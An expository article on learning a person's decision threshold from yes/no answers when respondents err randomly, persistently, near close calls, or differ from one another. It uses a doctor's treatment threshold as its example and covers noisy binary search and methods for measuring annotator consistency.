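# Eliciting preferences from people who answer imperfectly: random errors, mixed groups and limited evidence

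## What is being asked, and the ways an answer can be wrong

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants, or which rule they would like a decision to follow, by asking them questions. It is used in finance, recommendation systems and the training of large language models (Chen and Liu, 2026, *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*). Each question is usually small, such as a choice between two options or a yes or no about a single case. A method then infers the underlying preference from a series of answers. Most methods assume that the respondent is consistent, is one person and has weighed all the evidence. Real respondents often violate these assumptions, and how much a questioner can still learn from them depends on how they do so.

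*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies what decisions reveal about the person who makes them. In its example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before anyone knows whether the patient is having one. The posterior probability q is the chance, given the evidence in the case, that treating is the correct decision. A questioner can ask the doctor, "Would you treat a patient whose chance of a heart attack is x?" The doctor says yes when x is at or above some threshold c, which the questioner wants to find.

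The question is informative because it involves uncertainty. If a patient is certainly having a heart attack, or certainly not, every doctor gives the same answer. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine the traveller if a perfectly accurate test had come back negative. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people disagree, and their choice depends on how they weigh freedom of movement against public health.

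### From four costs to one threshold

The doctor's decision can turn out in four ways, each with a cost. We write each cost as C with two indices, the decision first and the truth second, where 1 stands for "treat" or "heart attack" and 0 for the opposite. C10 is the cost of a needless treatment, C01 is the cost of a missed heart attack, and C11 and C00 are the costs of the two correct decisions.

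Treating has an expected cost of q·C11 + (1 − q)·C10. Not treating has an expected cost of q·C01 + (1 − q)·C00. The doctor does best to treat when the first sum is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

q·(C01 − C11) ≥ (1 − q)·(C10 − C00).

Solving for q gives the rule "say yes when q is at least c", with

c = (C10 − C00) / (C10 + C01 − C00 − C11).

Suppose a needless treatment has a loss of 1, a missed heart attack has a loss of 9, and correct decisions have no loss. Then c = 1/10. At q = 0.1, treating and not treating have the same expected loss, 0.9. At q = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.8 for treating and 1.8 for not treating. At q = 0.05, it is 0.95 for treating and 0.45 for not treating.

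The derivation needs each mistake to cost more than the matching correct decision (C10 > C00 and C01 > C11). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If exactly one fails, the best policy is to give every patient the same answer. Elkan also notes that multiplying all four costs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision. The answers can therefore reveal c but not the costs themselves. For example, a doctor with costs of 1 and 9 makes the same decisions as one with costs of 10 and 90.

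Medicine's version of the formula is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which sets the treatment threshold at 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. A benefit nine times the harm again gives 10%. The threshold depends on the treatment. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (de Alencar, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) presents a worked method for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries, with a threshold of 10% for calling out the catheterization team and 75% for giving clot-dissolving drugs, which can cause serious bleeding. The paper describes both figures as pragmatic targets. The 0.1 in the running example is also an illustration, not a clinical standard.

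To test whether doctors decide by a threshold, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of lung clots and leukaemia and varied the ratio of benefit to harm. Fewer chose to treat when the ratio was lower, as a threshold model predicts. But of the three versions tested, the one based on expected costs alone fitted their choices worst, and one that also allows for intuition and regret fitted best. A doctor may therefore have a usable threshold c that isn't simply a ratio of costs. The formula also assumes that the costs stay the same as the probability changes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show that this assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that the treatment should prevent, because the same harm then enters the calculation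 twice.

### Asking and observing

A questioner can estimate c by asking the doctor or by looking at which patients the doctor treats, and the two methods can give different answers. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared them for drugs that prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Guidelines recommend these drugs only for patients at "high risk". They asked 214 physicians what probability of a clot they would call high risk, and the median answer was 5%. In the records of 47,889 patients from the same hospital group, the predicted risk at which half the patients received the drugs was 1.25%.

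Part of that fourfold gap may come from the comparison itself. The survey dates from 2023 and the records from 2017 to 2020, nobody matched the answers to the same doctors' prescriptions, and asking what counts as high risk is not quite the same as asking whether a doctor would treat. But there are also general reasons to expect a gap. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may find it hard to judge comparisons in the abstract. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) uses treatment recommendations because physicians estimate probabilities poorly.

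Observing also has a drawback, because the observer has to wait for borderline patients to turn up, while a questioner can ask about them immediately.

### Seven questions without a mistake

The simplest way to choose the queries is bisection. At the start c could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the questioner asks about x = 0.5. A yes means c is at most 0.5, and a no means it is higher. Either answer rules out half the range, and the next query is at the midpoint of what remains. With a doctor whose threshold is 0.1 and who makes no mistakes, the exchange runs as follows.

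| Query | x | Answer | Where c can still lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | yes | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | no | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.09375 | no | 0.09375 to 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.109375 | yes | 0.09375 to 0.109375 |
| 7 | 0.1015625 | yes | 0.09375 to 0.1015625 |

The last interval is 1/128 wide, so its midpoint, about 0.098, is within 1/256 of the truth. No seven yes/no questions can guarantee a narrower interval, because seven answers can form only 2⁷ = 128 patterns. Three more queries would narrow the interval to a width of about a thousandth.

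*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to a harder kind of query. The respondent, such as a doctor who diagnoses cancer, compares two diagnostic programs by how many mistakes of each type they make. Each round halves the range of possible trade-offs. The paper proves that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, and that no method can improve on that rate.

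If each of the doctor's answers flips at random with probability 0.2, all seven are correct with probability 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. In the other 79% of runs, at least one answer is wrong, and a single wrong answer loses the true value because bisection never returns to a range it has discarded. In general, the chance of losing the true value is 1 minus the product of each step's chance of keeping it (Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*).

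A flip rate of 0.2 is somewhat pessimistic but not absurd. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same option about 75–85% of the time. If random flips were the only cause of the inconsistency, the flip rate would be between roughly 0.08 and 0.15, and the chance of seven correct answers would be between a third and a little over a half.

The damage an error does depends on when it occurs. Suppose the doctor, whose true threshold is 0.1, wrongly says no to the first query, at x = 0.5. The range becomes 0.5 to 1, so all six remaining queries fall above 0.5. The doctor correctly says yes to each, and the search ends with the interval from 0.5 to 0.508. The questioner concludes that the doctor minds a missed heart attack about as much as a needless treatment, when the doctor actually minds it nine times as much. The error can't be detected from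 the answers, because a flawless doctor with a threshold of 0.505 would have given the same seven. If the doctor had instead made the error on the seventh query, the final interval would have shifted by just one place, to 0.102 to 0.109. Noise-tolerant searches avoid this problem by treating the half of the range that an answer counts against as less likely instead of deleting it.

### Five kinds of imperfection

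Random flips are only one way for answers to mislead. Keep the doctor's threshold at 0.1.

- Random flips: the doctor mishears the question or presses the wrong key, with the same probability r on every query and independently each time. It makes no difference whether the query is about a 9% patient or a 90% patient.
- Persistent errors: the doctor gets a particular query wrong, and gets it wrong again whenever it comes back, so asking twice adds nothing. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, study the sorting of a list by comparisons with this defect, where no algorithm can reliably get the whole order right.
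- Close-choice errors: the doctor never hesitates over a 90% patient but might go either way at 9% or 11%. Chen and Liu describe this with a smooth curve, on which errors become rarer as the options move apart in value. Hiranandani and colleagues assume a sharp margin instead: if the options differ in value by less than the margin any answer is possible, and otherwise the answer is correct.
- Answers from different people: the questioner puts each query to whoever is on shift. Every doctor may be entirely consistent, but each has their own c. In the survey by Mittman and colleagues the physicians' answers ran from 1% to 10%.
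- Limited evidence: the doctor decides as well as anyone could from blood pressure and heart rate, but ignores the electrocardiogram. Judged against q, which takes in all the evidence, some of these decisions look like mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell treat this as a systematic departure from the best rule, with no randomness in it at all.

It is hard to tell these apart with only a handful of answers. A yes and a no to the same query could come from a random flip, a close choice or two doctors who disagree. There could also be no error, because a preference can change with circumstances. A doctor who treats more readily on a night shift, when no cardiologist is in the building, may mean both answers. Chen and Liu therefore keep this case separate from response error. Two matching answers don't prove reliability, because a persistent error also repeats.

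### Three possible outcomes

The questioner wants to know how close a method gets to c as the number of queries increases. In the best case, the method recovers c to any accuracy, meaning that for any tolerance ε and acceptable probability of failure δ, some finite number of queries brings the estimate within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ. Bisection always achieves this when the doctor answers without error.

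Other methods improve for a while and then reach an error floor, an inaccuracy that remains however many queries follow. For the earlier doctor with costs of 1 and 9, treating and not treating differ in expected cost by 10·|x − 0.1|. If the answer can be wrong in any way whenever that difference is below 0.2, every query between 8% and 12% is unreliable. Doctors with thresholds of 0.09 and 0.11 could then both switch from no to yes at exactly 0.10, and no further query would separate them.

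Hiranandani and colleagues prove a bound on the error that has two parts. One shrinks as the search continues. The other is proportional to the square root of the margin within which answers may be wrong, and more queries do not reduce it. Because of the square root, this second part is larger than one might expect when the margin is small. Near the best rule, moving the threshold a little hardly changes the total cost, so rules with noticeably different thresholds can look almost equally good to the respondent.

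In the worst case c is not identifiable, even roughly, because very different thresholds produce the same answers. If a doctor flips half of all answers at random, for example, the answers are no more informative than coin tosses. Strictly speaking, c is not identifiable above an error floor either, but knowing it to within two percentage points may be all a hospital needs. The problem is familiar in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the fact that several different goals typically fit the same behaviour equally well.

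A perfectly reliable doctor's preferences can be just as hard to infer if every case is clear-cut. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when the evidence never leaves any doubt, any method of estimating c from decisions will be off by ε or more at least half the time for some value of c. This holds for any ε below a quarter and any number of decisions.

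## Measuring how a respondent errs before trusting the answers

The answers to a bisection search always fit some threshold perfectly, even when one of them is wrong. To find out how a doctor errs, the questioner has to use some queries to check the doctor instead of narrowing the range.

The four basic checks are to ask the same person a question twice, ask several people the same question, include cases with an obvious answer, and look for anyone who says yes at one value but no at a higher one. The five imperfections produce different patterns of answers.

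| Imperfection | Same person, same query again | Different people, same query | Obvious cases | A yes below a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | answers differ equally often on every query | answers differ | wrong as often as any other case | possible at any distance |
| Persistent errors | answers match | answers differ unless people share the error | sometimes wrong, and wrong again | possible, and comes back |
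| Close-choice errors | answers differ near c | answers differ near c | correct | only near c |
| Answers from different people | answers match | answers differ between their thresholds | correct | possible when the two queries go to different people |
| Limited evidence | answers match | answers match if people ignore the same evidence | wrong if the ignored evidence settles the case | possible when q ranks the cases |

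### Repeating a query within a session

If the doctor's answers flip at random with probability r, two answers to the same query disagree when exactly one of them flips. The first can flip while the second does not, with probability r(1 − r), or the other way round, with the same probability. The expected share of disagreeing pairs, d, is therefore

d = 2r(1 − r), which gives r = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

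If 18% of pairs disagree, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8 and the flip rate r is 0.1. The flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because either answer can be the wrong one. A flip rate of 0.9 would produce the same 18%, so the formula assumes that the doctor is right more often than wrong.

A handful of repeats gives a very rough estimate. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.1 and the questioner asks six queries twice each.

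| Disagreeing pairs out of six | Chance of this result | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.21 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.5, or no solution |

The most likely result is close to the truth, but the questioner can't know whether they got it. After one disagreement in six pairs, a 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.4% to 64%, which allows any flip rate from 0.002 to 0.5. Even six matching pairs are compatible with a flip rate of about 0.27. With 18 disagreements in 100 pairs, the interval for r narrows to about 0.06 to 0.16. Few doctors would sit through that many repeats, so a questioner will usually have to pool pairs from several doctors and settle for an average flip rate. Separate estimates can take many repeats per person. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021), each choice came up 60 times, twice in each of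 30 sessions, to estimate an error rate for every person on every choice.

Economists have many such measurements for choices between lotteries. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 155 people made the same 47 choices between gambles four times in one session, and a person's answers to the same choice matched 80.7% of the time. In the second, 28 people made 72 choices twelve times over three days, and 76.0% of answers matched. If random flips caused all the mismatches, the flip rate r would be about 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. An earlier study with similar gambles found 89.8% agreement, but it compared only neighbouring rounds.

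Participants' choices became more consistent as the first experiment went on, but they chose the gamble with the higher expected value, the usual standard for a good choice, less often. They increasingly picked whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome. A falling disagreement rate can therefore mean that a respondent has settled on a shortcut.

The formula for r also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. A doctor who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it, which makes r look too small. People may also change their answers on purpose, and a questioner who counts these changes as slips will overestimate the flip rate. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between lotteries, with some questions repeated three times. When the repeats were far apart and unannounced, 90% of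 people changed their answer to at least one question. When told that each question would come three times in a row, 71% still did so. Most of them later said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge, and 29% of all participants paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide. People varied their answers almost only on questions where neither option was clearly better. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that forcing a choice on someone who is undecided can likewise produce arbitrary answers.

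### Repeating it on another day

A doctor who says no on Monday and yes on Thursday may have made an error or changed their mind. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, separates the two by repeating each query within sessions as well as between them. The model assumes that a person's real preference stays fixed during a session, so two different answers in one session must include an error. Let p be the probability that the doctor truly means yes in a given session. Then

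- two yeses have probability p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,
- two noes have probability pr² + (1 − p)(1 − r)²,
- one of each has probability 2r(1 − r).

Since p does not appear in the last line, disagreement within a session measures r even if the doctor's threshold moves between sessions. In Birnbaum's example, someone answers the same question twice in each of 20 sessions, choosing one option both times in the first eight sessions and the other both times in the last twelve. If all the answers were independent draws with a 60% chance of the second option, about 48% of sessions would contain both answers. No session does, so the person makes no random errors but has changed preference once. Birnbaum also cites real people who reversed their answers to all twenty choices between one block of questions and another.

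The model can also be tested, because it implies that respondents switch from yes to no as often as from no to yes. A clear imbalance would show that answers drift within the session, perhaps through fatigue. The model's sharp division between sessions is only an approximation. Spicer and colleagues found that consistency fell gradually as more rounds separated two answers, and that giving the answers on different days made no further difference.

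*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on moral choices. Participants were asked online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. To hide the repetition, the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

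Stability here is the share of a person's answers that match that person's more frequent choice. On the comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was about 99%. On the four that divided people most, it was between 86% and 90%, so people departed from their usual choice 10–14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a figure of around 10–18%. Individual scores on these comparisons ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six.

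These percentages are not comparable with the lottery results, which count disagreeing pairs. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will disagree with themselves in about 24% of pairs. The low end of the scale is also misleading. A person who tossed a coin at all twenty presentations would score 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

The gap between 1% and 14% is hard to explain by random flips, which would affect every comparison equally. Two other findings also count against carelessness. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. On the divisive comparisons, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6 for the others). Answers were less stable when the two patients had closer scores, which the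 researchers calculated by estimating how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained. The number of differing features mattered less, since one comparison that differed on all five still had 99% stability.

This complicates finding a threshold, because the close calls are also the queries that provide the most information about where it lies.

Boerstler and colleagues also asked whether people's way of deciding had changed between sessions. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people and about 88% for models trained on a simulated person who followed one fixed rule. The researchers conclude that people's way of deciding did change. But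 their simulated person never made an error, and errors would make the session models differ more even if a person's weights stayed the same.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, gives better evidence of real change. It covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, each of which showed six comparisons twice. Average instability on those comparisons was 6–20%, again higher when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, which a constant error rate would not cause. The correlation was weak (−0.12), so most of the disagreement had some other source. Some people came to rely on fewer features over time, and the choices alone could not show whether they had grown tired or had worked out what they cared about. Fatigue would be a reason to use the early answers,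 while reflection would be a reason to use the later ones.

People who rate the outputs of AI systems are no more consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of chatbot responses to their own queries, then judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. If the other 24 were all full reversals, the flip rate would be 0.2. Agreement was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. This fits the idea that errors are more common when the choice is close, but with only 46 and 29 comparisons in the two groups, the gap could easily have arisen by chance.

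### Asking several people

When 60% of doctors say they would treat a 9% patient, the other 40% may have higher thresholds, or some of them may have made errors. One answer per doctor is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Each of the following groups would say yes 60% of the time.

| Doctors who truly mean yes | Flip rate | Yes on the first asking | Doctors who change their answer on a second asking |
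|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 62.5% | 0.1 | 60% | 18% |
| 100% | 0.4 | 60% | 48% |

Only the last column differs. Birnbaum's equations apply here unchanged, with p as the share of people who truly mean yes. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) therefore requires each person to answer each question at least twice. It also allows errors to be more common among people with one preference than the other, but estimating that difference takes more than one repeated question.

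In one of the kidney comparisons, the second answer helped explain why participants split almost evenly, 53% to 47%. If everyone had been close to tossing a coin, individual stability would have been around 59%. It was 86%, so most of the split came from people who disagreed with each other and usually stuck to their view.

Annotators rarely rate the same AI output more than once. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an assumption behind much of this work, that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under that assumption, a mistake can't be distinguished from a minority opinion. Random errors also change the shape of a group's response curve, and an average of single answers doesn't show how.

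Published agreement rates vary so widely that a questioner can't borrow one:

- In *TaP* (2025), annotators who could choose either response or a tie agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs.
- In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared AI-generated research ideas gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they directly opposed each other in just 10% of cases. Most of the mismatches involved one person calling a tie.
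- In *JudgeProfile* (2026), agreement among seven raters ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the pair. Most of the 23 pairs were there because AI judges had disagreed about them, so the low figures say little about ordinary pairs.
- In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967.

Part of the variation comes from how agreement is measured. Two raters' scores can correlate almost perfectly even when one always scores a few points higher than the other. Allowing ties lowers exact agreement without creating any real conflict between raters.

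High agreement, whether between people or between repeats, does not show that the answers are right. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared two rounds of judgments about the contributions of 50 research papers. The top choice matched 74% of the time for people and 92% for a language model, but, as the paper notes, the model could be repeating the same bias each time. People can also agree because they misunderstand the question in the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater will pass every consistency test while answering the wrong question, and probably the only way to find out is to ask how they understood the question.

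### Cases with an obvious answer

If a doctor declines to treat a 95% patient, the cause is probably a random flip, inattention or a misreading of the question, because the case is not close. Obvious cases also resolve the ambiguity in the formula for r, since a doctor who had reversed the yes and no buttons would get nearly all of them wrong. The questioner can also choose obvious cases that reveal when a doctor is using limited evidence. For example, a patient with normal blood pressure and heart rate but an unmistakable electrocardiogram is an obvious case only to a doctor who looks at the electrocardiogram.

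To check respondents, the kidney studies included patients described as losing years of life from a transplant. Spicer and colleagues used pairs in which one gamble was plainly better than the other. Their first experiment showed three such pairs four times each and excluded anyone who chose the better gamble fewer than 10 times out of 12. Someone guessing at random would pass only 2% of the time. But a respondent with a flip rate of 0.1 would fail 11% of the time, and excluding people after one wrong answer would remove 72% of such respondents. A strict test therefore discards many people whose answers a noise-tolerant method could have used.

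Passing says little about how someone answers near the threshold, where a careful doctor may still waver.

### A yes below a no

A doctor with a fixed threshold who says yes to a 20% patient should also say yes to a 60% patient. Checking for violations of this order doesn't require repeating queries, but it does require queries outside a bisection search, because the answers in such a search can never violate the order.

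The distance between the two queries helps to identify the cause of a reversal. If a doctor's threshold is 0.1, a yes at 9% and a no at 11% could be a close-choice error. That can't explain a yes at 20% and a no at 60%, which would suggest a random flip, a persistent error, two different doctors or a threshold that moved between the queries. With a flip rate of 0.1, the probability of this second reversal is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the lower query were at 5%, below the threshold, both answers would have to flip, and the probability would be 1%. Because such reversals are rare even when answers flip at random, a short run of well-ordered answers is weak evidence of reliability.

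Asking both questions again also helps, because a reversal that disappears was probably noise. If it returns, it may be a persistent error, or the respondent may have a reason for it. For instance, the questioner may have described the 20% patient as young and the 60% patient as too frail for the treatment.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a similar check on ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. For four pairs of requests, they decided in advance which was more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (8%), a rater reversed this order by more than 15 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the raters had no real opinion, but the order was the researchers' own judgment, so some raters may have disagreed with it.

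For choices among several options, the equivalent is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum had 220 people judge each choice four times to separate genuine cycles from those caused by random errors. Violations of this kind came to only about 3%.

### Dropping inconsistent respondents

Using these checks to remove the least consistent people can change the result as well as reduce noise. In the harm ratings, raters who were less inconsistent than the median scored requests 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

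The consistency scores may also be too unreliable for the purpose. Nitsch et al. (2022) found that measures of how consistently individuals choose had moderate to poor reliability in data on food, risk and social choices. A doctor might therefore score as erratic on six repeated queries and as dependable on the next six.

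## When answers are flipped at random

If the doctor's answers flip at random, further queries can make up for the errors. The number needed depends on how the questioner uses them.

Suppose the flip rate r is 0.2 and c is a whole percentage from 1% to 100%, so there are 100 possible locations. The questioner wants to find the right one with a failure probability δ of at most 5%. If the doctor never erred, bisection would take at most seven queries.

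### Repeating each query

The simplest remedy is to ask each bisection query several times and act on the majority answer. With 13 answers, the majority is wrong if at least seven flip, which happens with probability 0.0070 when r is 0.2. The search needs seven correct majorities, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993⁷, or 4.8%. With 11 repeats, the chance of failure would be 7.9%, so the questioner needs 13 repeats at each of the seven steps, or 91 queries.

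Fixing the number of repeats in advance is wasteful, because some votes are much clearer than others. If yes and no start out equally likely to be correct, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each no divides them by 4. The odds therefore depend only on the size of the lead, so a vote of 7 to 6 gives odds of 4 to 1, while 7 to 0 gives 16,384 to 1.

The questioner can end each vote once one answer has come up seven times, since the remaining repeats can't change the result. The search then takes about 61 queries on average. It is better still to stop when one answer leads by four, which makes the odds 256 to 1 that it is correct. The search then takes about 46 queries on average and fails 2.7% of the time.

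All these figures are optimistic when the answers come from people. A doctor who hears the same question several times in a row will remember the earlier answers, or may vary them on purpose, as most of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did. The questioner can hide the repeats only by mixing in other questions, because bisection can't choose its next question until the vote on the current one ends.

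### Keeping a probability for every location

The other remedy never discards a location. The questioner starts by giving each of the 100 locations a probability of 1% and asks about the median, the value of x that comes closest to having half the probability on each side. The questioner then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities, multiplying those of locations that agree with the answer by 1 − r = 0.8 and the rest by r = 0.2. Dividing by the new total makes them add up to 1 again. When the two sides start out equal, the update multiplies the side that agrees with the answer by 1.6 and the other by 0.4.

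Suppose the doctor's threshold is 10% and the second answer is wrong.

| Query | x | Answer | c is 1–31% | c is 32–50% | c is 51–100% | c is exactly 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 31.0% | 19.0% | 50.0% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 50% | yes | 49.6% | 30.4% | 20.0% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 31% | no (wrong) | 19.7% | 48.4% | 31.8% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 43% | yes | 31.5% | 55.8% | 12.7% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 36% | yes | 49.3% | 45.7% | 5.0% | 1.59% |
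| 5 | 31% | yes | 79.6% | 18.4% | 2.0% | 2.57% |

After the first yes, each location up to 50% has a probability of 1.6% and each higher one has 0.4%. The lowest 31 locations together have 49.6%, so the next query is at 31%. The wrong no cuts the probability of the true threshold to 0.64%, but two correct answers restore it. The fifth query is at 31% again, so the doctor can correct the wrong answer, even though nothing had marked it as suspicious. In ordinary bisection, a wrong no at the second step would have permanently ruled out 10% as the threshold.

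The questioner can stop when a single location has a probability of at least 95%. If r is correct and all the locations were equally likely at the start, that location will be the true one at least 95% of the time. By then the median will mostly have been at 9% or 10%, the two queries that separate a threshold of 10% from its neighbours. So this method also repeats queries, but mostly where the answer is still in doubt.

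### How many queries it takes

Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed this kind of search in 1974. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, restate their result. For n locations, the expected number of queries is at most

[log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − r)/r)] / (1 − H(r)),

where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

When each answer is flipped with probability r, the entropy H(r) measures, in bits, how uncertain it is whether a given answer was flipped. An error-free yes or no can carry up to one bit of information, while a noisy one can carry at most 1 − H(r). With r = 0.2, H(r) is 0.722, so each answer carries at most 0.278 bits.

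The numerator is the amount of information the search has to collect. Singling out one of 100 locations takes 6.64 bits, and reducing the chance of failure to 5% takes another 4.32. The last 2 bits allow for overshoot, because the final answer can change the odds by more than the search still needed. The total is 12.97 bits, and dividing by 0.278 gives about 47 queries.

The table compares this bound with the two forms of repetition, again for 100 locations and δ = 5%. Each vote stops at a lead of three, four or six, depending on the flip rate.

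| Flip rate r | Bits per answer | Fixed majority vote | Vote until one answer leads (average) | Burnashev–Zigangirov bound (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 49 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 91 | 46 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 245 | 104 | 103 |

With only 100 locations, then, repetition with a sensible stopping rule needs about as many queries as the bound allows. But the bound is an upper limit, and a good search can need fewer. A sharper formula by Gu and Xu, which Gretta and Price also restate, gives about 30 queries for r = 0.2 without its smaller terms, although that is only a rough guide when n is as small as 100.

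The gap widens as the number of locations grows, because more locations require more steps and voting has to get every step right. With 200 locations, the fixed vote needs 15 repeats at each of eight steps, or 120 queries. The Burnashev–Zigangirov bound rises by only 3.6 queries, to about 50. Gretta and Price tested a Bayesian search on a harder problem, in which the error rate varies with the query. With a billion locations, simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many queries as their search.

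Information theory also sets a lower limit that applies to every procedure. To name one of 100 locations with near certainty, the questioner needs 6.64 bits, and at 0.278 bits per answer that takes about 24 queries. The requirement is slightly weaker if the questioner may fail 5% of the time. Gretta and Price prove that the average must then be at least

(1 − δ)(log₂(n − 2) − 1) / (1 − H(r)),

which is about 19 here. The factor 1 − δ reflects a loophole. A procedure that may fail 5% of the time can give up before the first query in nearly 5% of cases, which lowers its average. Gretta and Price use this trick themselves, in an algorithm whose name begins with "Silly".

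Random flips therefore slow a search down but don't limit how accurate it can get. Halving the tolerance ε takes about 3.6 more queries, compared with one more when no answers are flipped. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson studied the version in which c can be any number between 0 and 1, and showed that the Bayesian method's error shrinks geometrically.

At r = 0.5, c is no longer identifiable. H(0.5) is 1, so an answer carries no information, and the update multiplies both sides by the same number. Just below 0.5, c is identifiable in principle, but finding it takes a great many queries. The information in an answer is roughly proportional to γ², where γ = 0.5 − r is the margin by which the probability of a yes differs from one half. At r = 0.4 the bound is about 400 queries, and at r = 0.49 it is about 38,000. If the questioner knows that the flip rate is above 0.5, they can reverse every answer,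 so a doctor who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is wrong 10% of the time.

### When the same error comes back

If the doctor's errors are persistent, a wrong answer to a query will be the same in all 13 repeats. The Bayesian method also fails, because it treats each repeat as new evidence and assigns more and more probability to the wrong value. The questioner has to ask different questions that bear on the same unknown.

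*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats persistent errors as the natural model for a single human respondent. Under this model, if two possible rankings differ in only one comparison, no method can tell them apart with probability greater than 1 − r. The same limit applies to thresholds. Thresholds of 9% and 10% imply different answers only at x = 9%, so if the doctor has a 20% chance of a persistent error there, no other question can help to decide between the two.

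Thresholds that are further apart are easier to distinguish. For example, thresholds of 10% and 20% imply different answers to ten queries, and the doctor would have to get at least five of these wrong for 20% to fit at least as well as 10%. The probability of that is 3.3%.

Suppose the questioner asks once about every percentage from 1% to 99%, then picks the threshold that contradicts the fewest answers. If errors on different queries are independent, the true threshold is the sole best fit only about 36% of the time, but the estimate is within 11 percentage points of it at least 95% of the time. With independent flips, the questioner could have found the exact percentage with fewer than half as many queries.

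Asking about 9.1% and 9.2% as well would reduce the error only if the doctor's mistakes there were independent of the mistake at 9%. They probably aren't, since whatever makes the doctor misjudge a 9% patient will usually apply to a 9.1% patient too.

In a bisection search, the questioner could replace 13 repeats of the query at 50% with one query at each percentage from 44% to 56%. These queries all have the same correct answer unless c lies within that range. When it does, their correct answers differ and a majority vote no longer works.

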